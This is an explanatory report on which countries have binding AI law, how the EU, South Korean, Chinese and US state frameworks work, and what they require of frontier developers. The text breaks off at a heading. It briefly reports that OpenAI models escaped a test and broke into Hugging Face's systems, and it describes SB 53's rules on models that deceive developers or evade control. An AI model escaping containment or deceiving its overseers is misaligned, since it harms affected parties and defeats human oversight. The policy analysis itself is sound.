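# Countries without binding AI law and the effect on competition over AI safety

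## What a national AI framework is and why its absence could matter

A national AI framework is the set of laws, policies and public offices through which a country governs artificial intelligence (AI), which is software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Many governments have written AI strategies and principles, but fewer have passed laws that impose duties and penalize breaches. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions and found that four relied only on voluntary schemes.

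People who worry about this gap mostly fear that companies racing one another may skimp on safety, and that governments, hospitals, banks or armies may hand decisions to AI systems that are not ready to make them. A missing statute could lead to either outcome only through several intermediate steps, each of which is open to dispute.

### From strategies to statutes

Governments tend to start with non-binding documents. The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, a survey by Simpson, Denney and colleagues for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observes that a country's AI governance often, if not always, begins with a national strategy or an ethics policy. A national AI strategy sets out what the government plans to fund, whom it will train and which industries it hopes to build. Ghana and Nigeria are among the countries that have recently adopted one. Stanford HAI's yearly survey,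 the *AI Index Report 2026*, warns readers to treat such strategies as evidence of intent, because its data record their publication and not what happened afterwards.

Strategies are a form of soft law, as are principles, guidelines and codes, and anyone may ignore them without penalty. *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (Oweke), for example, describes India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines as non-binding principles that rely on existing laws and institutions. Regional bodies can also issue soft law. Southeast Asian states share a set of AI guidelines, but Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026) point out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that adoption and enforcement depend on each state's discretion and capacity. They add that AI already makes decisions in hiring, credit scoring and public services in the Philippines.

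A binding AI law is a statute or regulation that places duties on those who build or use AI and that a public authority or court can enforce. A law's title doesn't show whether it meets this definition. According to Stanford HAI's summary, Japan's 2025 AI act mainly promotes research and use, requires the government to write a basic plan, and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister. That makes it closer to a strategy written into statute.

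The narrowest binding laws cover particular uses of AI. In March 2025, for example, China's regulators finalised rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. Comprehensive laws cover the whole economy and place heavier duties on riskier systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example. A third kind of law covers frontier developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. These categories overlap, since the EU Act also has a chapter on general-purpose models, the broadly capable kind behind chatbots.

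SB 53 is a state law, so it is exposed to preemption, in which a national government overrides state or provincial laws on the same subject. The White House wants Congress to replace the various state AI laws with federal legislation, though Oweke thinks a divided Congress is unlikely to pass it quickly.

### What a working framework contains

A binding law can have little effect without duties, an authority with staff, access to information, penalties and a route to redress. The *EU AI Act* has provisions on all five, and AGORA's copy of the 2024 text shows how they fit together.

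The Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it in the course of its work. For example, the firm that writes a program for sorting job applications is the provider, and the employer that runs it is the deployer. The Act bans some practices for everyone. Systems that it classes as high-risk will have to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and monitoring. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

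Each EU member state designates market surveillance authorities, the kind of office that takes unsafe toys off the shelves, to check compliance, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Member states have been slow to set up their side. Of the 21 covered in Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had a national AI law in force by June 2026. Ten others, including France and Germany, still had bills pending that would name authorities, define their powers and provide for sanctions. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to understand fast changes in AI and adapt their rules, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 scientists from every region.

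Inspectors also need access to a product's inner workings. Under the EU Act they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its developer used to train and test it. An authority can obtain the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to judge compliance and that tests and audits have failed to settle the matter. For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand access to the model itself and appoint outside experts to evaluate it.

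Fines for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with a turnover of €10 billion risks €700 million. For most other breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €140,000. Authorities can also order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system, normally within 15 working days, which may harm a company selling the system more than a fine would.

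The last component is redress for people affected by AI systems. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, and the consolidated wording in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* confirms that the July 2026 amendment kept this right. A person adversely affected by a significant decision involving a high-risk system, such as a loan refusal, can also demand a clear explanation of AI's role in it. These rights are modest. The authority must take a complaint into account in its work, but the complaint article does not promise compensation, so a claimant who wants money has to rely on other law.

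### Two feared consequences

Safety competition is rivalry in which each developer's effort on safety depends on what the others do, so the overall level of effort can fall or rise. Similarly, if one of two roofing firms in a town stops putting up scaffolding, it can quote a lower price, and the other must follow or lose work. But if homeowners' insurers start refusing firms without scaffolding, the same rivalry pushes both to take more care.

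An AI safety floor is the minimum testing and protection that the law requires of every developer it covers, just as a rule might require every roofer to use scaffolding. Where there is no such minimum, the nearest substitute is a safety framework, which is a developer's own published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross their internal risk thresholds. But according to the United Nations panel, developers set those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification.

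Premature delegation is giving an AI system authority over an important function before it has been shown to be reliable and before anyone can effectively check or reverse its decisions. For example, a hospital might dismiss its interpreter and rely on a translation program to tell patients about their treatment. For Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, the United Nations panel cites machine translations that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" and smallpox into syphilis. The program would be a flawed but supervised tool if a bilingual nurse read each message before it reached the patient, but without the nurse, no one in the room could catch such mistakes.

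Delegating work to AI can be beneficial. The same panel credits AI with helping to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It attributes the good results partly to an existing care network that made sure patients received follow-up treatment.

### The claim in four links

Put together, the argument that missing laws make AI more dangerous runs as follows:

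1. Many countries have no binding AI law.
2. Developers, and the governments that use AI, therefore face no safety floor.
3. Rivalry then rewards those who take less care.
4. Developers do weaker safety work as a result, and institutions delegate important functions to AI too early.

The number of countries without binding AI laws is a poor guide to whether the missing laws matter. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13, according to figures reproduced by the United Nations panel. A statute in Ghana would hardly change what a Californian company tests before a launch, but it could greatly change how a Ghanaian bank or ministry uses the finished product. The fear about safety competition therefore depends on the laws of the few states that host frontier developers, while the fear about premature delegation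 depends on the laws of every state where people use AI. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that for most governments accountability matters most at deployment, because they have so little influence over development. Among the host states, Chee (2026) reports in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that China has several binding regulations and the United States has no national AI law.

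A country without its own AI law may still have minimum safety requirements for AI. These may come from general law on negligence, product safety or privacy, or from foreign law. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. If a company then decides that one product standard for all markets is cheaper than two, its products follow European rules even in countries that never adopted them, a process known as the Brussels effect. A country with a comprehensive AI law may also leave large areas without minimum requirements. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market.

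Whether rivalry rewards carelessness depends on who bears the harm from an accident and how well customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Results in formal models of racing depend on similar conditions. Governments can also engage in regulatory competition, setting looser or stricter rules in response to other governments, usually to attract investment or keep a technological lead. In *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, Simpson sees the EU Act as the high point of AI regulation and a more recent trend towards tempering limits on AI in the name of competition and innovation. Regulatory competition would produce that trend, but so would governments concluding that the earlier rules were clumsy.

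Incentives may also fail to change what institutions do. Managers sometimes resist the temptation to cut costs, and institutions delegate work to AI for reasons unrelated to competition. A hospital may use a translation program because it cannot find an interpreter. Competition would not have caused that decision, but a duty to test the program first would still protect the hospital's patients.

### Why the missing laws might matter less

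Sceptics of new legislation can argue that market pressure, existing law and existing regulators already encourage companies to take care. A company whose diagnostic software misreads scans will lose hospital customers and may face lawsuits, and a better-known company has more to lose. Existing law already covers much of this conduct. Even the EU AI Act's *Recital 170* says that Union and national law already provide effective remedies to people whose rights AI has harmed. Existing regulators also have expertise that a new AI office would have to acquire, such as a banking supervisor's understanding of lending.

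Legislation can also do harm by leaving companies unsure which duties will bind them, as happened for two years in Colorado. The governor signed an act in May 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. Legislators tried to narrow it in 2025, failed to agree, and pushed the main compliance dates back to mid-2026. Stanford HAI treats it as a case study in how hard it is to put sweeping rules into practice. Chee reports that the state has since limited the law.

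Poorer countries object for a different reason: safety rules written by the leading AI countries could shut out everyone else. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Advocates of legislation also cannot point to a record of success. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from statutes to corporate codes, and found little evidence that they work in practice.

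These objections are strongest where the harm is ordinary and traceable, as with a wrongly refused loan or a misread scan, because the victim knows that something went wrong, a court can set damages, and the company can pay them. They are much weaker where outsiders cannot observe how careful a developer has been. Customers notice when a chatbot is slow, but they cannot tell how hard the company searched for dangerous behaviour before release. Governments often cannot tell either. According to the United Nations panel, companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, official experts see mainly the test data that developers choose to share, and assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill." A developer's reputation cannot suffer for carelessness that nobody can see. Liability applies only after the harm has happened, and no developer would have enough money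 to fully compensate the victims of a sufficiently large accident.

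## Which countries have binding AI law

At least thirty countries have a comprehensive AI law in force. Twenty-seven of them are EU members, which share one law, the AI Act. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan each passed their own, and all three laws took effect between January and March 2026.

Some of these laws are better documented than others. The Korea Legislation Research Institute publishes an English version of South Korea's act, which has articles on high-impact AI, investigations and fines. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that Vietnam's National Assembly adopted Law No. 134/2025/QH15 on 10 December 2025 and that the law entered into force on 1 March 2026. The source for Kazakhstan's law is Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a survey of 178 countries by a consumer technology website. Comparitech did its research in early 2026, so the survey would not include any later changes.

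The EU's AI Act applies in stages, the first in February 2025 and the last in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the EU's single market without being EU members, and the Act will apply to them only once it becomes part of their agreement with the EU. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, still listed it as not applicable in any of the three.

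Most other governments have something weaker, such as rules for one use of AI, a law that mainly promotes the industry, an unfinished bill or a set of guidelines. Many lack even a national AI policy. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that 73 of the 135 countries in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI have a national AI policy or equivalent, which leaves 62 without one.

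| Group | Country | Main law and date in force | Enforcing authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive law | 27 EU states | AI Act, in stages from February 2025 to August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities; European Commission for general-purpose models | European Parliament, October 2026 |
| Comprehensive law | South Korea | AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Korea Legislation Research Institute, text with January 2026 amendment |
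| Comprehensive law | Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence, 1 March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Hogan Lovells for the dates; Comparitech for the authority |
| Comprehensive law | Kazakhstan | AI law, January 2026 | Comparitech names none | Comparitech, early 2026 |
| Rules on particular uses | China | Generative AI measures, 2023; labelling rules, 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other regulators | Cullen International, July 2026 |
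| Rules on particular uses | United States | Take It Down Act, 2025; many state laws | Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors; state authorities | Stanford HAI, to the end of 2025 |
| Law that mainly promotes AI | Japan | AI promotion act, 2025 | None; a headquarters under the prime minister coordinates policy | Stanford HAI, to the end of 2025 |
| Law that mainly promotes AI | El Salvador | AI law, in force by early 2026 | National Artificial Intelligence Agency | Comparitech, early 2026 |
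| Bill pending | Brazil | Senate approved the bill in December 2024 | None yet | Comparitech, early 2026 |
| Waiting for the AI Act | Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein | Not yet applicable | Norway has chosen its communications authority | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
| Soft law only | Singapore | None | None | Cullen International, July 2026 |
| No national AI policy | 62 of 135 countries | None | None | Global Center on AI Governance, September 2025 |

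The last row is the least certain. A country without a national AI policy may still have a guideline for its banks or hospitals. It is also hard to show that a country has no AI rules at all, because many surveys, such as the tracker by Simpson and colleagues, cover only some jurisdictions.

### The four comprehensive laws

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The newest ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The three laws outside the EU also rank systems by risk, but they require less.

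The heaviest duties in South Korea's act apply to "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring software. Employers must tell applicants before using such software. Large foreign companies may also have to appoint a representative in the country. The US government's International Trade Administration lists the thresholds: yearly revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million), yearly AI revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or a million daily users in South Korea.

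Comparitech puts the fines at just over $20,000, about 0.003% of yearly revenue at the first of those thresholds. But the ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost a large company far more. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the act also promotes the industry by requiring the government to support AI research, data centres and small businesses.

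Vietnam passed two laws covering AI within six months. The first, the Law on Digital Technology Industry, passed in June 2025, divided AI systems by risk and required labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of a person. Its rules looked binding, but Comparitech found no stated penalty for companies that break them. The law took effect at the start of 2026, and two months later the new AI law replaced its provisions on AI and added penalties.

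Kazakhstan's law bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, infer their emotions without consent or enable social scoring. It also requires labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. Comparitech judges the law less detailed than the EU's act, and so more open to interpretation by officials.

Even these laws have large gaps. In 29 of the 33 countries that Comparitech counts as having comprehensive legislation, the military and the police are exempt from at least some of the rules. The other four have no relevant bans to exempt them from.

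### Narrower rules, promotion laws and unfinished bills

China regulates AI through separate rules for different services rather than a single law, and Cullen International treats it as the most extensive example of this approach. The 2023 measures on generative AI, which produces text or images, require developers to specify who a service is for and to keep minors from relying on it too heavily. Labelling rules followed in 2025.

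The US Congress has legislated on particular harms. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a report. It applies to people who misuse AI and to the platforms that host the results, but places no obligations on companies that only build the models.

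State legislatures have done much more. They passed 150 AI-related bills in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020, by Stanford HAI's count of bills that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". California has passed 62 since 2016, while Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none. These counts don't measure how strict the laws are. The Texas act of 2025 began as a broad proposal, but legislators removed most of the duties on private companies before they passed it. Courts may also strike down some state laws, because a presidential order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge them.

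El Salvador is a borderline case. Comparitech discusses its AI law alongside the comprehensive ones, but reports that it doesn't list unacceptable practices. Claudia Ortiz, a Salvadoran legislator, pointed out that only one provision deals with the ethical use of AI. That makes the law closer to Japan's promotion act than to Kazakhstan's law.

India is another borderline case, between soft law and binding rules. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (Goswami, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as self-regulation and voluntary disclosure, but also reports that in 2025 the government announced an amendment to its information technology rules to deal with misleading synthetic content. India could reasonably go in either group, depending on whether a few clauses in a general internet regulation count as AI law.

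Comparitech counted 47 countries with AI legislation in preparation. Brazil's bill is among the most advanced. The Senate has approved it, but in early 2026 it still needed a vote in the lower house. Pending bills do not reliably become law. Canada's government introduced an AI bill in 2022, but it had effectively failed by 2025. One of Argentina's bills expired the same year, and another stalled.

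### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of countries with AI law differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

Comparitech looked for national legislation written for AI or digital technology, excluding state laws and older laws that happen to cover AI. It found comprehensive legislation in 33 of 178 countries. Another 47 were preparing laws, which left 98 with neither. It also scored each country out of 14, giving two points for an enacted AI law, one for a proposed law, and further points for features such as fines or protection against bias, regardless of whether the law was applied.

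Of the 33 countries, 27 are EU members. Comparitech appears to count South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, China and El Salvador among the other six, but does not name the sixth, which could be Japan. The total is higher than 30 because Comparitech uses "comprehensive" loosely, to include China's separate regulations and El Salvador's promotion law. The article also has at least one error, listing a Chinese regulation on synthetic media under the EU. Its totals are useful as an estimate, but individual entries need checking.

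The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence for its Global Index on Responsible AI from November 2023 to September 2025. Of 215 recent AI-related frameworks, 164 (about three in four) were non-binding. The index also counts 73 countries with a national AI policy, but this figure cannot be compared with Comparitech's 33 because a national policy is usually soft law. The evidence stops a few months before the laws of South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan took effect.

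Cullen International's July 2026 comparison covers 14 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Four had adopted or proposed a comprehensive law, five imposed binding duties by amending older laws or issuing regulations, and four relied on voluntary schemes. The United States was in its own category because it has no comprehensive federal law and the federal government discourages state rules, though several states are adopting them anyway. Binding rules look much more common here than in the global surveys, partly because the sample is mostly large or technologically advanced economies and partly because "adopted or proposed" includes bills as well as laws.

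Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts the AI-related bills that G20 countries passed into law from 2016 to 2025, including 25 in the United States, 17 in South Korea, 10 in Japan and 1 in China. A large bill with many AI provisions counts as one law. China's total is presumably low because it tends to regulate AI through rules issued by regulators rather than legislation. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

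Japan, China and the United States show how much depends on the definition:

| Country | Has it passed any national statute on AI? | Does one national law place duties on AI companies across the economy? | Does any enforceable national rule deal specifically with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, 10 | No, its 2025 act mainly promotes AI | Unclear; the 2025 act is weak evidence of one, but other statutes may contain some |
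| China | Yes, but only 1 | No, it has separate rules for separate services | Yes, extensively |
| United States | Yes, 25, the most in the G20 | No | Yes, but only on narrow subjects such as intimate deepfakes |

The United States has the most AI statutes in the G20 and China has among the fewest, but China is well ahead on enforceable national rules. The third definition is the most useful for judging whether companies must meet a minimum safety standard, though a country that satisfies it may still require very little on safety. For example, a rule that synthetic video must be labelled does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

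General rankings of AI governance measure binding law even less directly. The Government AI Readiness Index by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ranks 195 countries on how well their governments can use AI to benefit the public, and accepts soft law as an alternative to legislation. The United States ranks first. Norway has the highest score in the Global Index on Responsible AI, although the AI Act did not yet apply there. Brazil, which has only a bill, scores 63 points to South Korea's 48.

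Press summaries can also fail to distinguish laws from proposals. *Brave new world* (2026), an AFP overview in The Star, describes countries "from Brazil to the United Arab Emirates" as implementing frameworks that are either risk-based rules or guidelines meant to encourage innovation. This is a reasonable way to sort governments by their aims, but it groups Brazil's unfinished bill with the AI Act, which already carries heavy fines.

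### Where the binding laws are

Of the thirty countries with a comprehensive AI law, 27 are EU members and three are in Asia. None is in Africa, Oceania or the Americas. In Latin America, Brazil has a bill and El Salvador has a law to promote AI. In North America, some US states have AI laws, and a Canadian bill failed.

The thirty countries with comprehensive laws develop few of the most advanced models. Based on the United Nations panel's figures, they produced at most 13 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, so their laws apply to the leading developers mostly when those developers sell products there from abroad.

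In the Global Index, a framework case means that a country has some law, strategy or guideline covering one of the index's topics, such as transparency or children's rights. In the richer Global North, 42% of these cases are non-binding, compared with 78% in the poorer Global South. One strategy can produce several cases, so the percentages are not shares of laws or countries.

Africa has the lowest average score of any region on the index, 22 out of 100 against a world average of about 35. The index includes 170 documented cases from 39 African countries, of which only 21%, or about 36, were legally enforceable. Most of the others were strategies, guidance or draft policies. Six countries scored above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco.

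Governments in the South are adding policies quickly, but from a low base. Between the first and second editions of the index, the average number of topics that a Southern country covered rose 88%, from 2.5 to 4.7, while the Northern average rose 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. The gap between the two averages still grew, from 5.7 topics to 6.4. Most of the new Southern policies are soft law, so a ministry there can often buy an AI system from abroad and use it without breaking any AI-specific rule.

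### From adoption to enforcement

After a law passes, its rules have to start applying, an office has to be given the job of enforcing them, and that office has to use its powers. Even in the EU, many governments are still assigning the job of enforcement.

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities that check AI systems. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that nine had done so fully. Twelve had made announcements, proposed a law or appointed one of the two kinds of authority required. The other six, including Austria and Belgium, had appointed none. Cullen International found that four countries had a national AI law in force that month. This is fewer than nine partly because a government can appoint an authority without passing a statute. Hungary did so by government decree, and Ireland through a ministerial regulation that gave the job to 15 existing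 bodies.

Denmark, France and Greece top Comparitech's ranking with 13 points out of 14 each, but a high score for legal text does not guarantee enforcement. In June 2026, France's plan for its authorities was still a bill, and Greece had not appointed any authorities. Κομνηνού (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the Greek parliament passed its law in mid-July.

Denmark's position is less clear. Its AI law has been in force since August 2025 and names the Agency for Digital Government as the main authority. But a year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had not appointed a national supervisor and that people had no Danish office to complain to. Both may be true, because the 2025 law may cover only the rules that applied at the time and not the transparency duties that began in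 August 2026, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

Official lists can be incomplete. In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them awaiting a final decision. It listed none for Denmark or Finland, although both had passed laws naming one. Schrepel's *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (October 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills and argued that differences in enforcement now test the EU's single market more than differences in the rules do.

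Companies also lack the technical standards that would set out in detail how to comply. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and a second one in August. The first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. The delay is one reason EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

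Enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models is further along, because one office in Brussels handles it. The Commission gained its powers on 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents. These requests are a use of legal power, but they fall well short of independent tests or fines. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

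South Korea has a binding AI law, but enforcement is mostly on hold. During a grace period of at least a year, its ministry will generally put off investigations and fines outside exceptional cases, according to the International Trade Administration. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the country set up its AI safety institute in November 2024 and a national strategy committee in September 2025, but had not addressed the policy centre that the act also calls for. The laws of Vietnam and Kazakhstan are less than a year old, so there is little record of their enforcement yet.

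The Global Index found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases worldwide where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. These figures are weak evidence of enforcement, because the index accepts many kinds of evidence that a government has acted on a policy, including budgets, programmes and consultations. A government could meet that test by paying for a training course, without inspecting any companies.

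The results within Africa fit that reading. African governments had acted on about 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but on only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Skills policies are probably easier to carry out, because a ministry can open a training course without confronting anyone. Protective policies also lag elsewhere. Of the 135 countries in the index, 55 had a framework on children's rights in AI, and only 27 of those showed any sign of putting it into practice.

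### What the figure of 118 countries measures

UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* cites a 2024 UN report that counted 118 countries that had joined none of the main international efforts to govern AI, and only seven, all of them developed, that had joined every one. The 118 figure measures participation in international discussions and agreements, so it is not a count of countries without domestic AI law.

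Countries that join international AI initiatives do not always pass AI laws at home. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, but has no comprehensive federal AI law. Its signature is not yet binding, because the convention takes effect only after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Comparitech found that none had done so by early 2026. A government that has joined no international initiative can still pass a strict AI law.

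The figure is also out of date as a measure of participation. In August 2025, all 193 UN member states endorsed a resolution creating a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every member has a seat. If the Dialogue counts as one of the initiatives, the number of countries outside all of them falls from 118 to zero without any change in national law.

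## What the laws require of the companies building the most capable models

Most AI laws govern what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants or making deepfakes. Only the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act place duties on frontier developers because their models are unusually capable. China's rules also apply to its frontier developers, but through the services they offer to the public.

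The EU, the two US states and South Korea all use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. They count the operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication, that the developer's chips perform during training. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. The measure is crude because engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

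### The European Union

The EU has the lowest threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

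Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A company from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. *Article 55*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires them to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, and report serious incidents.

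The Act does not specify which tests to run or what result would be bad enough to act on. A voluntary Code of Practice adds some of this detail, and the European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the signatories OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Providers that do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

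The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test the model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The EU's delay to its high-risk rules did not directly affect these powers.

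So far the AI Office has been gentle with providers. The Commission calls technical talks with them its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks fail. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's first formal requests, sent on 24 August 2026, which included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

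A small office depends heavily on companies to report their own accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### California and New York

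California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes any later fine-tuning. The state places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), limits the term to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have caused the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

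Each large developer must publish a safety framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The state doesn't choose the danger thresholds, and a company that rarely uses outside assessors could apparently comply by saying so.

The law requires a company to follow its own published framework, and a company that breaks a commitment in it risks a fine. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague. The company may also weaken a commitment at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

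The developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how outsiders were involved. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU Act, under which comparable disclosures go to regulators. Because California requires publication, journalists, customers and rival researchers can read the results, but developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material.

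California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow. If a model hacked another company and did $20 million of damage but injured nobody, its developer would probably not have to report it. The main exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

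New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and nearly the same duties on frameworks and transparency reports, but shortens the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts every two years and to pay a share of the regulator's costs.

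That regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it can issue its own rules. California did not give its emergency office a general power to do so, so New York's requirements may expand more easily.

Fines are low in both states. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the ownership statement.

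The larger fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but neither state's fines for breaching those duties apply to it. A well-funded company with few customers could be in this position.

Neither California nor New York gives officials the EU's power to demand access to a model and test it. California relies partly on insiders, and protects safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Earlier Californian proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI, according to Steptoe. Brookings presents the narrower law as a deliberate first step that lets the state collect evidence through disclosure before it regulates more. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a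 bill introduced in May, would make large developers hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks.

### South Korea and China

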